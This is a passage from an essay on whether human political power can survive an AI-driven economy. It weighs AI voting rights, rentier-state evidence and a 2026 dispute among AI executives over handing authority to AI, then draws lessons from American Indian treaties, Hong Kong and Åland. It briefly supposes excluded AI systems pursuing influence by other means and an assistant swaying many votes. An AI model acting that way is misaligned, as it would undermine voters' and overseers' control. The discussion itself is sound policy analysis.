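Goldstein and Salib accept that one vote for each AI would break democracy, but argue in *Liberalism Forever* that the system can adapt. They think elections do several jobs that would still need doing in a machine economy.

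One of these is to make leaders provide things that benefit everyone. Goldstein and Salib rely on selectorate theory, which explains a government's spending by the number of supporters its leader needs to stay in power. A dictator who needs 100 supporters can give each of them $10 million out of $1 billion. A president who needs 50 million votes could give each voter only $20, so clean water or better roads will win more support for the same money. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason this would stop working in the far future. But the leader provides what the winning voters value. If most of those voters were AI systems, cheap power and cooling water might win more votes than clean air.

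Elections also make promises believable. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite that fears a revolution offers to share its wealth. The poor don't believe the offer, because the elite can withdraw it once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because taking it away would require broad consent or a coup. Goldstein and Salib suggest that poor AI agents might have the same conflict with human leaders and the same interest in redistribution, which could make them allies of poor people.

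The third benefit is that voters can correct mistakes. They don't have to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the government. This is a good defence of human voters who understand much less than the machines around them, but they may not always be able to tell. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years people will have no idea what is happening in finance, politics or science, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). People would still notice shortages in the shops, but they might not notice a slow loss of power while goods were plentiful.

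To let AI systems into this arrangement safely, Goldstein and Salib suggest several rules:

- AI systems that serve a particular person would have no vote, because it would only duplicate that person's.
- AI systems with preferences of their own could vote, but their combined share would stay below a fixed fraction of the total.
- The law could limit copying, or require each new AI to have randomly varied political views or basic liberal values.

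They would put many of these rules in the constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them. They cite older protections against an overbearing majority, such as the US Senate, which gives small states as many seats as large ones, and the Bill of Rights, which puts some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking.

Capping AI systems' share of the vote would help a lot, but a large bloc could still decide most elections. Suppose eight trillion AI voters share 20% of the total vote and eight billion people share the other 80%. One person's vote would count as much as 4,000 AI votes. But if the AI systems all voted the same way, as copies probably would, their side would need only just over 30 of the remaining 80 percentage points, or just over 37.5% of the people. With a cap of 5%, it would need about 47%.

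The rule on copying would be harder to apply. Officials would have to decide whether a model running on a million computers was one voter or a million. Somebody would also have to choose the range from which each new AI's political views were drawn, and whoever did so would have more influence on elections than any party.

### Keeping the vote human

The simplest safeguard is to give AI systems no vote. Election officials can count people, at least roughly, and nobody can create a million new adults just before an election. Human voters also have views that no company programmed into them. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right that a government can hardly ever take the vote back, people couldn't correct the mistake of giving it to AI systems too early, but a later parliament could still grant it if they had waited too long.

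Fairness is the main argument against a permanent ban. The Regulatory Review reports a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI systems will have some kind of inner experience within a decade. If trillions of AI systems had such experience, a government elected by 0.1% of the population would look like the aristocracies that democracy replaced. Exclusion might also be dangerous, because AI systems that couldn't influence a government by voting would have more reason to try other means. Goldstein and Salib leave open which rules would be best, partly because nobody knows whether AI systems have welfare that matters morally.

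A country could compromise by giving AI systems a chamber that can propose and delay laws, while a chamber elected by people keeps the final decision. This would give AI systems a peaceful way to complain without letting anyone buy control of the government. The country would still need a way to count AI systems, but a mistake in the count would do much less harm.

Even if only people can vote, they may take their opinions from machines. If half of voters asked the same AI assistant for advice, and it changed how one in 20 of them voted, 2.5% of all votes would change. If those votes all switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two would change by five percentage points, enough to decide many elections.

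### When the state no longer needs its voters

Votes might also lose their force even if only people can cast them. Suppose workers earn 60 out of a national income of 100, the owners of machines and other capital get 40, and the government taxes all income at 30%. Wages bring in 18 of the government's 30, or 60%. If capital income then grows a hundredfold and wages stay the same, wages bring in 18 out of 1,218, or about 1.5%. The government could lose all the revenue from wages with little effect on its budget, and it might not need human soldiers either.

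States that depend on oil are the closest thing to a test. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports were markedly less democratic five years later, after allowing for differences in income, religion and earlier government. The pattern also held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for farm exports. Ross found some support for three explanations: rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can pay for stronger security forces, and growth based on oil doesn't bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

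Comparisons like this can mislead, because a country may depend on oil for the same reasons that it has a bad government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time in a 2011 study, using records from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the period matters. Foreign companies kept much of the oil money until the 1970s, when governments took control of it. After that, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

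This evidence supports a narrower fear than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Oil money helps rulers who have never had to face a real election avoid one, but it is much less clear that it brings down a working democracy. Norway had given all men the vote by 1898 and all women by 1913, more than half a century before it found oil. The state now takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax, but it saves most of the money in a fund and spends only about what the fund is expected to earn. The state also still needs its citizens, because the fund pays for only about a quarter of the national budget, taxpayers cover most of it, and both men and women are conscripted. Norway shows that voters can control an enormous windfall if they get their institutions first, at least while the state still needs them.

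Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil states is a mistake. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, whose theory of such states applies only where the money comes from abroad and only a few people are needed to collect it. A state that taxed AI would be taxing its own citizens' property, and the owners could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike. Redistribution would also let more people buy a share of the machines, so the state would depend on a larger group. Goldstein and Salib add that a majority could vote to expropriate or regulate even a single company that owned all the AI labour.

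The first part of this reply is convincing only if ownership is widespread. If a few companies owned the machines, the state would depend on them. The second part assumes that somebody will carry out what the majority votes for. Today a president who ignores an election needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them will refuse. If machines did the policing and the fighting, the president might only need to control the system that gives them orders. Goldstein and Salib answer that new weapons may also make ordinary citizens more dangerous to a government, but a democracy that depended on that threat would be a frightening place to live.

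Voters would be safer if no single person or company could command the machines that replace soldiers. A constitution could require several offices, held by people and independent of one another, to approve any use of force inside the country. A few such offices could be enough, but people would have to fill them before the government stopped needing soldiers, because afterwards they would have little to bargain with.

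### The argument among AI companies

In November 2026, whether people should keep such decisions at all became a public dispute. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason, as in the case for self-driving cars, that once a machine is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even wrong.

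Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

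Executives at rival companies disagreed without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I want people to have the agency over the future" and, as Castro reports, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation of a handover is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who expects one welcomes it.

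Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in safety or efficiency would justify people giving up the right to govern themselves, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too called handing over government "a terrible idea". He has a "mixed" view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because their companies are automating the same work. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

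The two sides publicly say nearly the same thing about who should govern. They differ more on how much to automate, though all of these companies sell automation, and Amodei named limits he would accept. He thinks people should supervise AI systems that build their successors, and that some uses may have to slow down or stop while workers adjust.

His distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible, but a government could hand over governing one task at a time. Suppose a ministry lets an AI system decide disability benefit claims because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes. Each claim is a task, but after ten years the system has decided millions of them, the officials who used to do the work have retired, and nobody in the ministry can explain why some kinds of claim succeed and others fail. Voters could still replace the minister, but the new minister would have to rely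 on the same system unless the ministry had kept enough people who knew how to decide a claim.

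## American Indian reservations

People who have no vote in a stronger neighbour's government have to rely on its promises. The United States ratified about 370 treaties with American Indian tribes between 1778 and 1871. In many of them, a tribe gave up most of its land and kept a smaller area, called a reservation, for its own use. The economy around the reservations grew fast, and the country's population rose from about 39 million in 1870 to 123 million in 1930. By then most of the reserved land had passed to outsiders. But reservations still exist, and tribes have won back a good deal of self-government.

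### The Fort Laramie treaty

The Sioux, or Oceti Sakowin, are a group of related peoples on the northern Great Plains. In 1866 and 1867 they fought the US Army over a road through their hunting grounds to Montana's goldfields, and did well enough that the government agreed to close the road and abandon the forts along it. In the *Treaty with the Sioux*, signed at Fort Laramie in 1868, the United States also set land aside for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". The reservation covered about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills.

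The government promised to keep settlers out and to punish any of its citizens who wronged the Sioux. It also agreed that no later treaty could give up land the Sioux held in common unless three-quarters of their adult men signed it. Under this clause, nobody could lawfully move the boundary without the consent of the people inside it.

The Sioux kept the right to hunt on certain lands outside the reservation "so long as the buffalo may range thereon". Commercial hunters had killed almost all the buffalo on the northern plains by the early 1880s, so this right would have become worthless even if the government had never taken it away. The loss of the herds also left many Sioux dependent on government food, which the treaty guaranteed for only four years.

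### Gold in the Black Hills

An army expedition under George Custer found gold in the Black Hills in 1874. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the army at first kept the government's promise. General Philip Sheridan ordered his troops to use force against prospectors, but he also let it be known that he would support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's treaty rights.

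In 1875 the government tried to buy the Black Hills. The Sioux leaders knew about the gold and would not sell for less than $70 million. The government's commissioners offered $6 million, or a rent of $400,000 a year, and the talks failed. That November President Ulysses Grant decided that the army should stop keeping miners out, and settlers poured in. His officers were to carry out the order "quietly", and the decision was to stay confidential.

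Many Sioux were hunting outside the reservation that winter, as the treaty allowed. The government ordered them to return by the end of January or be treated as hostile, although the weather made the journey impossible. The army then attacked them. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876 but soon lost the war, and those who surrendered had to give up their horses and weapons. In August Congress refused to pay for any more food until the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. New commissioners arrived with a finished agreement, and 10% of the adult men signed it. Congress made it law anyway in February 1877.

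The treaty was clear enough, but only the government that had signed it could enforce it. To keep its promise, the government had to send soldiers against voters who wanted gold, in order to protect people who could not vote. Once Grant had withdrawn the soldiers, thousands of miners were living in the hills, and the government acted as though the law had to change to fit their presence.

### Payment without consent

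No court could hear the Sioux's claim to the Black Hills until Congress passed a special law in 1920. They sued in 1923 and lost in 1942, then started again before a new claims commission. A lower court later remarked that a more "ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in American history. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the hills in 1877, plus 5% interest.

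Simple interest of $855,000 a year added about $88 million over 103 years, for a total of roughly $105 million. Compound interest would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion.

The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land, and taking the payment would mean accepting the sale. The government invested it for them, and by 2011 the fund held $1.3 billion (PBS, 2011), while unemployment on the Pine Ridge reservation was above 80%. Divided among 100,000 people, the fund would come to $13,000 each. Nauman's *Black Hills still not for sale* describes how the Oglala Sioux president, Frank Star Comes Out, repeated the refusal when a reporter asked the government for the current balance. The Oglala want the figure kept private, partly because publishing it would put pressure on tribes to hand out the money.

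The three-quarters clause was supposed to let the Sioux refuse any offer. The courts treated it as a right to compensation instead, and the other side's judges set the amount a century later. Owners who can claim only compensation have to accept the official valuation and cannot hold out for a price such as $70 million. Since no court would return the hills, the tribes have turned to Congress. *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal* (Perez, 2026) reports that all nine tribal nations in the state voted in June 2026 to develop a law that would return federal land in the Black Hills. Supporters also want to protect the region from mining and water pollution, according to *Tribes working to get Black Hills land returned* (Rooney, 2026).

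### How allotment moved the land

Tribes lost far more land through allotment, a policy that divided common land into private plots. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) describes the coalition behind it. Reformers thought private farms would help Indians assimilate, while local politicians and land speculators wanted the land for settlers. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide up reservations, with 160 acres for each head of a family and 80 for each single adult.

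Suppose a tribe with 2,000 members has a reservation of 500,000 acres, and the members receive an average of 100 acres each, or 200,000 acres in total. The government declares the remaining 300,000 acres surplus and opens them to settlers. It keeps the proceeds in a fund for the tribe, and Congress decides how to spend the money.

The government at first held each member's plot in trust, normally for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and owed no tax on it. From 1906 officials could end this protection early for anyone they judged "competent". The owner then had full title, known as fee simple, and could sell or mortgage the land but had to pay property tax on it. If half the members in the example get full title and sell, their people are left with 100,000 acres, a fifth of what they had.

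Many owners had little choice about selling. They owed the tax in cash, and the county could take the land if they didn't pay. Officials gave some owners full title that they hadn't asked for. The government often spent no more than $10 a person each year on farm equipment, according to the encyclopedia entry *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*, and it sometimes forced owners to lease land it thought they weren't using productively. Other owners were defrauded.

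Even a fair sale harmed the rest of the tribe, because the selling family kept the whole price while the tribe lost part of a continuous territory. One sale made little difference, but after hundreds of them the tribe might be a minority on its own reservation, trying to govern scattered plots among neighbours who answered to the county and the state. Some supporters of allotment wanted this result. In 1901 President Theodore Roosevelt called the policy "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass".

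Tribal land fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to FEMA's training page *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. Butler and Gutmann's *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs* compiles an official series with similar figures, 136.4 million acres in 1887 and 49.4 million in 1934, though the series omits individually owned land in many years.

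Historians usually attribute about 27 million acres of the loss to individual plots and about 60 million to surplus and other land that tribes gave up. In Butler and Gutmann's series, more than a third of the decline happened in the first three years, before most families had plots to sell. Much of that early decline came from large agreements to give up land, including the one that broke up the Great Sioux Reservation in 1889. For that agreement, the government did collect signatures from three-quarters of the men, after heavy pressure.

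The right to sell land did less damage than the decision about how much land each person needed. Once outsiders had decided that a family needed 160 acres, they could describe the rest as waste. In a machine economy, people might want a law that exempts a fixed area of land per person from a land tax, but such a law could invite the same argument about the rest of their land.

In a 2021 study in *Science*, Justin Farrell and colleagues used historical records to compare the land where tribes once lived with the land they hold now. They found that the total area had fallen by 98.9%, counting overlapping territory separately for each tribe, and that 42% of the tribes had no recognised land. The land tribes still hold has more extreme heat than the land they lost and is less likely to lie above valuable oil and gas.

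### Lone Wolf and the power of Congress

The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache of what is now Oklahoma also had a treaty with a three-quarters clause. In 1892, 456 of their men signed an agreement to divide their reservation and sell the surplus. The government's agent counted 562 adult men, according to the court record on FindLaw, so 81% had apparently signed. Opponents said interpreters had misled the signers and the agent had undercounted the men. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued the government.

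In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the treaty's signature requirement could not limit Congress's authority over the tribes, and that Congress could override a treaty by passing an ordinary law. The government had already opened the land to settlers in 1901, while the case was in court, and more than 50,000 people moved in.

The 1980 Black Hills decision softened this rule, but Congress can still take a tribe's land. The judges in *Lone Wolf* had presumed that Congress acted in good faith. Courts now have to examine whether Congress really tried to give the tribe the full value of its land, and award compensation if it didn't.

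A dispute in Idaho shows that this power still matters. Courts blocked a land exchange between the federal government and the Simplot company because of the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes' treaty rights. The exchange would let Simplot expand its storage of phosphate waste. In December 2026 it returned as part of a defence bill in Congress, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho’s Shoshone-Bannock Tribes push back against BLM, Simplot land swap* (2026). Congress could therefore allow the exchange even if the courts accept the tribes' reading of their treaty.

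### What happens when nobody can sell

Congress ended allotment in 1934 with the Indian Reorganization Act. Plots already under full title stayed that way, while those still in trust remained there indefinitely. Neighbouring fields therefore ended up under different rules partly by accident, which gave Dippel and colleagues a way to measure the effect of a ban on sales.

Dippel and colleagues compared plots within the same two-mile-by-two-mile area, using satellite images taken between 1974 and 2012. Officials might have given full title to the best farmers or the best land, so the researchers also used two sources of chance variation in who received it. People born later received their plots later and were less likely to have full title by 1934. Government agents also rotated between reservations, and some approved more titles than others. Full title raised land use by about half a standard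 deviation, and the researchers estimate that it adds between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre.

The later version of the study covers about 91,000 plots. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Property rights, land use and economic development* (2023), owners with full title were 13% more likely to have built on their land and had 35% more of it under cultivation. One reason is that a bank won't lend against land it can't sell. The other is that the heirs to a trust plot share it without dividing it. If every owner has four heirs, a plot has 256 owners after four generations. Rent of $3,200 a year would bring each of them $12.50, and they would need to agree before anyone could build a house.

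Satellite images show whether somebody is using the land, but not who owns it or gets the income. Many of the plots with full title now belong to outsiders, so land can count as more productive in this study even though the tribe has lost it. People with a reserve in a machine economy might face the same choice between making land more productive and keeping it, because the most productive user would nearly always be a machine.

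A tribe can develop land it owns in common without losing the territory plot by plot, because the tribal government can make decisions for the whole area and lease part of it. Since 1974, development on this land has grown about as much, relative to the frozen individual plots, as development on land with full title. Dustin Frye, one of the researchers, also points to Mexico's 1992 land reform, which at first let farmers sell or lease only within their own community. A human reserve could have a similar rule that lets people sell land to each other but not to machines. Sellers would get less for their land, and the rule would have to cover companies that bought it on a machine's behalf.

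### Recovery

The 1934 act also encouraged tribes to adopt constitutions and allowed the government to return unsold surplus land. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Restoration of Lands Formerly Indian to Tribal Ownership* (1934) began to determine which land qualified. John Collier, the commissioner of Indian affairs, hoped to repair what he called, in a text that Salem Press reproduces, "the incalculable damage done by the allotment policy". By 1985, according to Butler and Gutmann's figures, tribal land had grown to 54.1 million acres, which recovered only about 5% of the loss since 1887.

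Self-government came back more slowly and with a serious reversal in the 1950s and 1960s, when Congress ended its recognition of more than 100 tribes and bands, and many lost their land. Congress later restored recognition to some of them. A 1975 law allowed tribes to take over schools, clinics and other services that federal officials had run for them, along with the money for those services. Many tribes now have their own courts and police. But tribes can't sell or lease trust land without federal approval, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, so the protection against losing land also limits what they can do with it.

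How well a tribe can govern itself makes a large difference to income. Dippel (2014) compared reservations that had combined several formerly independent bands with reservations that held only one. Income per person was about 30% lower on the combined reservations, even among reservations of the same tribe. He found a similar effect using the locations of nineteenth-century mining rushes, which gave the government a reason to pack bands together. Most of the gap appeared after tribes gained more control over their own affairs, which suggests that old divisions did more harm once tribes had more to govern. People sharing a human reserve might have even less in common than these bands did.

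### Casinos

State gambling laws generally don't apply on reservations unless Congress allows it. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not apply its rules to bingo and card games on the Cabazon and Morongo reservations, since the state allowed a lot of gambling elsewhere. Congress responded the next year by requiring tribes to negotiate agreements with their states before opening full casinos and to use the proceeds mainly for public purposes.

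Tribal gambling brought in $46.2 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, after paying out winnings but before other costs, according to the National Indian Gaming Commission's *NIGC Announces $46.2 Billion in FY 2025 Gross Gaming Revenues* (2026). The money came from 545 establishments belonging to 246 tribes, fewer than half of those the federal government recognises. In 2024, the largest 9% of operations took 55% of the revenue, according to *NIGC's $43.9B record, one year on* (2026). That is about $500 million for each of the 48 largest and $41 million for each of the others. A casino near a city can make a small tribe rich, while one on the remote plains may do little more than create some jobs.

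In a 2002 study, the economists William Evans and Julie Topoleski compared tribes before and after they opened casinos. They found that four years after a casino opened, employment had risen by 26% and the share of adults who worked but were still poor had fallen by 14%. Bankruptcies and some kinds of crime also rose in nearby counties.

Casinos are valuable to tribes because people outside want to gamble and their own states restrict it. If a state legalised casinos everywhere, a reservation would lose much of its advantage. Online prediction markets already let customers bet from home, and *Watchdog for $46 billion tribal gambling industry can't enforce the law* (Peters, 2026) reports that tribal leaders see them as a threat. The federal commission that oversees tribal gambling had no chair between January and August 2026, so it couldn't approve management contracts or enforce its rules.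 The Iowa Tribe of Oklahoma opened a Harrah's-branded casino that April, and its own small government staff ended up running it. A human reserve could earn money in a similar way only if machines, or their owners, wanted something their own laws denied them.

### A reservation under Tulsa

In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never abolished the Muscogee (Creek) reservation, which includes most of the city of Tulsa. Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man, had argued that Oklahoma could not prosecute him for crimes committed there because federal law requires serious crimes by Indians on reservations to be tried in federal court. Oklahoma had prosecuted such cases for about a century. The majority held that this practice could not end a reservation that Congress had not ended. State courts soon applied the same reasoning to other tribes, and most of eastern Oklahoma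 turned out to be reservation land.

*McGirt* changed which government could prosecute certain people and gave tribes a larger part in policing and criminal justice, but nobody in Tulsa lost a house. Two years later, also by five votes to four, the court let states prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. An old promise can regain its force if nobody has formally repealed it, but Congress can still repeal it. The *McGirt* majority accepted that Congress could abolish the reservation by saying so clearly.

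### Governing inside, asking outside

Tribes have regained much of their control inside reservations, including the power to tax, run courts, and decide who is a member. They still have little influence outside. The chronology in *American Indians 1933-1941* records that Congress did not give citizenship to all American Indians until 1924. Arizona and New Mexico kept many from voting until 1948, and by then the government had taken most of their land. People who identify only as American Indian or Alaska Native are about 1% of the population, so they can decide a close state election but need allies to defend a treaty in Congress.

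An 1835 treaty, signed as the United States prepared to force the Cherokee west, entitled them to a delegate in the House of Representatives "whenever Congress shall make provision for the same". The Cherokee Nation named a delegate in 2019. The House held a hearing in 2022 but didn't seat her.

Federal agencies must consult tribes about many projects that affect them, but usually don't need their consent. *How the Rush to Mine the Metal of the Future* (Hansel, Samon Ros and Myskow, 2026) reports that companies have staked claims for more than 100 lithium mines in the United States, and that tribes are among those most affected. Tribes sometimes win. In 2026 Indigenous and environmental groups stopped drilling at Pe' Sla, a sacred prairie in South Dakota, within a week, according to The Guardian's *A rare win in Indian country* (2026). But they had to organise a campaign, and may have to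 organise another for the next mine.

The federal government is still the tribes' trustee. More than 800 employees left the Bureau of Indian Affairs in 2025, and the government admitted it was falling short of its legal duties to tribes, according to headlines in the National Indian Law Library's *2026 Trust Fund Matters News Stories* (2026). A guarantor can weaken a reserve just by leaving a post empty or cutting the staff who keep the land records.

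### From tribes to people and machines

The Sioux had far more written protection than the Tasmanians, but it failed after the first valuable discovery inside their boundary, which was gold. Nobody can list everything in a human reserve that might one day be useful to machines, such as a mineral, a river for cooling or the sunlight on its fields. An agreement could, however, specify in advance who owns new discoveries and who sets the price. The 1868 treaty had a limited provision of this kind for railway damage, under which three assessors, one of them a chief, would set the compensation. But the president appointed all three, and no panel had the power to value the gold.

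A machine-run state that guaranteed a human reserve would have the same conflict of interest as Grant's government if its growth depended on what lay inside the reserve. It might not need force to get the land. Congress got its agreement in 1876 by refusing to pay for food. People who lived on a dividend from the machine economy could face a similar choice between giving up some land and losing their payments.

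But people start from a much stronger position than the Sioux did. They own nearly everything, hold every vote, and write the property law. They also make the machines and can try to train them to respect a boundary, while the Sioux had no say in how the settlers were brought up. For some time the pressure to open a reserve would come mainly from other people, such as the owners of machine companies, and voters could overrule them. Voters could also put the land in common ownership before anyone had a reason to buy it, and give the power to enforce the boundary to several institutions that would not profit from breaking it.

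Recovery might be harder for people in a machine-run economy than it was for the tribes. American judges and voters came to see the seizures as wrongs done to fellow human beings, and later to fellow citizens. Most Native Americans now live outside reservations, where they can work, vote and sue like anyone else. If machines had no use for human work and people had lost their votes, leaving the reserve would offer them much less. People would also be unwise to count on getting better terms later. The Sioux got their best terms in 1868, when the army wanted to end a war it was not winning. Eight years later they had no horses, no weapons and no food of their own, and the commissioners brought an agreement that was already written.

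## Hong Kong and Åland

The United States signed the Fort Laramie treaty and was the only government that could enforce it, but other countries took part in the promises of self-rule to Hong Kong and the Åland Islands. Britain handed Hong Kong to China in 1997 under a treaty that promised fifty years of autonomy. Hong Kong was one of the richest cities in Asia, but it has since lost most of its political freedom. Åland, a group of islands between Finland and Sweden, has governed itself within Finland since the 1920s under a settlement by the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. It has about 31,000 people and has never mattered much to Finland's economy, but nobody can lawfully change its autonomy without its consent.

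### Fifty years for Hong Kong

In the 1984 Joint Declaration (published by Hong Kong's Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau), China promised the city a "high degree of autonomy" in everything except defence and foreign affairs. Hong Kong would keep its capitalist economy, its currency and its own courts, including a final court of appeal. Its people would keep freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and the right to strike. Its government would be responsible for public order, and China would collect no taxes there. China said these policies would stay the same for 50 years, until 2047.

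The Declaration names no court or arbitrator, so Britain had no way to enforce it. The two governments set up a Joint Liaison Group, but the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau describes its job as holding consultations. The group stopped work at the beginning of 2000.

China's parliament, the National People's Congress, wrote the promises into Hong Kong's constitution, the Basic Law, in 1990, but kept the power to amend it. The parliament's Standing Committee, which acts for it between sessions, can interpret the Basic Law, so China could decide what its promises meant. The committee can also extend national laws to Hong Kong if they concern defence, foreign affairs or other matters outside the city's autonomy. It has to consult Hong Kong's government first but doesn't need its consent.

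In 1997 Hong Kong's annual output was $177 billion, or 18% of mainland China's $962 billion. In 2024 it was about $407 billion, or 2.2% of the mainland's roughly $18.7 trillion. Hong Kong's economy had more than doubled in dollar terms, but the mainland's had grown nearly twentyfold. People could fall behind a machine economy in the same way, even if their own output kept growing.

In 2019 a bill to allow extradition to the mainland set off months of huge protests, some violent. That November, opposition candidates won control of 17 of the city's 18 district councils. On 30 June 2020 the Standing Committee passed a national security law for Hong Kong. It created the crimes of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, punishable by up to life in prison, and let the chief executive pick which judges could hear such cases. Hong Kong's legislature never voted on it,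 and the public first saw the text when it took effect.

In March 2021 Beijing also rewrote the election rules. Voters had directly elected 35 of the legislature's 70 members. They now directly elect 20 of 90, and a committee vets every candidate. A party that won every directly elected seat would now be 26 seats short of a majority, instead of one. Turnout fell from 58% in 2016 to 30% in 2021.

The Chinese government says it was repairing the arrangement it had promised. Protesters had stormed the legislature, thrown petrol bombs and wrecked railway stations, and Beijing blames foreign governments for encouraging them. The Basic Law required Hong Kong to pass its own security law, but the city's government dropped its first attempt in 2003 after about half a million people marched against it. Chinese officials argue that national security is the central government's responsibility in every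 country, and that the election rules keep out people who would use public office against China. They can also point out that Hong Kong still has its own currency, low taxes and a free port.

Critics, including the British government, say China broke the Declaration. Opposition politicians had planned to win a majority in 2020 and vote down the budget, which under the Basic Law can force the chief executive to resign. In 2024 a court sent 45 people to prison for up to ten years over this plan. The judges held that legislators could not disregard a budget's merits and reject it to bring down the government. Critics say the defendants had only meant to use a power that the Basic Law gives legislators. The violence of 2019 is a much stronger reason for a law against petrol bombs than for vetting everyone who stands for election.

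In 2017 China's foreign ministry described the Joint Declaration as a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. Britain still considers it binding. After the security law, Britain let Hong Kong people with British overseas status move there and settle. More than 150,000 have gone, but Britain could do very little for those who stayed.

### A settlement for Åland

Sweden lost Finland and Åland to Russia in the war of 1808–09. When Finland became independent in 1917, nearly all the islanders wanted to rejoin Sweden. Finland offered them autonomy in 1920 and they refused it. The League of Nations (1921) then awarded the islands to Finland, on condition that it protect Swedish in the schools, keep land in the islanders' hands, limit newcomers' voting rights and appoint a governor whom the population trusted. Sweden's representative, Hjalmar Branting, protested that the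 League had taken little account of what the islanders wanted, but Sweden accepted the decision. The islanders owed their strong guarantees partly to this defeat, because Finland had to satisfy the League to keep the islands.

The law now in force, the *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (Finlex translation, 2021), lets Åland's parliament make the law on schools, health care, planning and the environment. The islands have a kind of regional citizenship called the right of domicile. Finnish citizens can apply for it after living there for five years if they speak adequate Swedish. Only people with this right can vote for the Åland parliament or own land there without restriction, so a rich outsider can't buy up the islands and then win control of their government. Finland can't change the principles of private land ownership on Åland unless the islands' parliament agrees.

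The act has no end date, and the same protection covers all of it. Finland's parliament can amend or repeal it only by the procedure for changing the constitution, and only if Åland's parliament agrees by a two-thirds majority.

Åland has only one of the 200 seats in Finland's parliament, but its right to refuse gives it some influence there. A treaty that conflicts with the act takes effect on the islands only if Åland's parliament approves it by a two-thirds vote. When Finland joined the European Union in 1995, Åland got a protocol that protects its domicile rules and, as The Northern Voices' *170 Years Without a Garrison* explains, the duty-free trade on the ferries to Stockholm. In matters within its own powers, Åland's government also writes Finland's position on how a common EU policy should apply to the islands.

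Separate treaties keep soldiers out of Åland. France and Britain made Russia promise in 1856 not to fortify the islands. In 1921 ten states, including Germany, France, Britain and Sweden, signed an agreement that also keeps the islands out of any war (FCDO, *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands*, 1922). Finland made a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in 1940. Finland may still defend Åland against an attack. According to The Northern Voices, none of these treaties has an exit clause. Governments have not always obeyed them, however. Russia built forts on the islands during the First World War, and Finland sent troops there during the Second.

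### The League disappears

The League had also promised to enforce the guarantees for the islanders. According to *International guarantees for territorial autonomies* (Spiliopoulou Åkermark, 2025), if Åland's parliament complained that Finland was violating the guarantees, Finland had to send the complaint to the League's Council with its own comments, and the Council was supposed to consult the international court on legal questions. The islanders never used this procedure. The League ceased to exist in 1946, and the UN neither took over its role nor rejected the guarantees, which Spiliopoulou Åkermark calls "frozen". Åland's autonomy has now lasted about eighty years without its guarantor, more than three times as long as the League was there to enforce it.

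Åland's politicians have asked several times for a new right of appeal. Spiliopoulou Åkermark suggests looking into arbitration, or an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, alongside the human rights bodies that already examine Finland's record. An earlier study for the Finnish committee on autonomy reform found little value in a new monitoring system, since the existing bodies could do more of the monitoring.

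### A dispute about security

Finland joined NATO in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Euronews' *Arming an archipelago* (2023) reports that some members of the incoming Finnish government wanted to be able to remilitarise Åland if Russia became more aggressive. A Finnish staff officer has since worked out how Finland might leave the treaties, but the government hasn't adopted the idea. In a March 2026 poll, 73% of islanders wanted to keep soldiers out.

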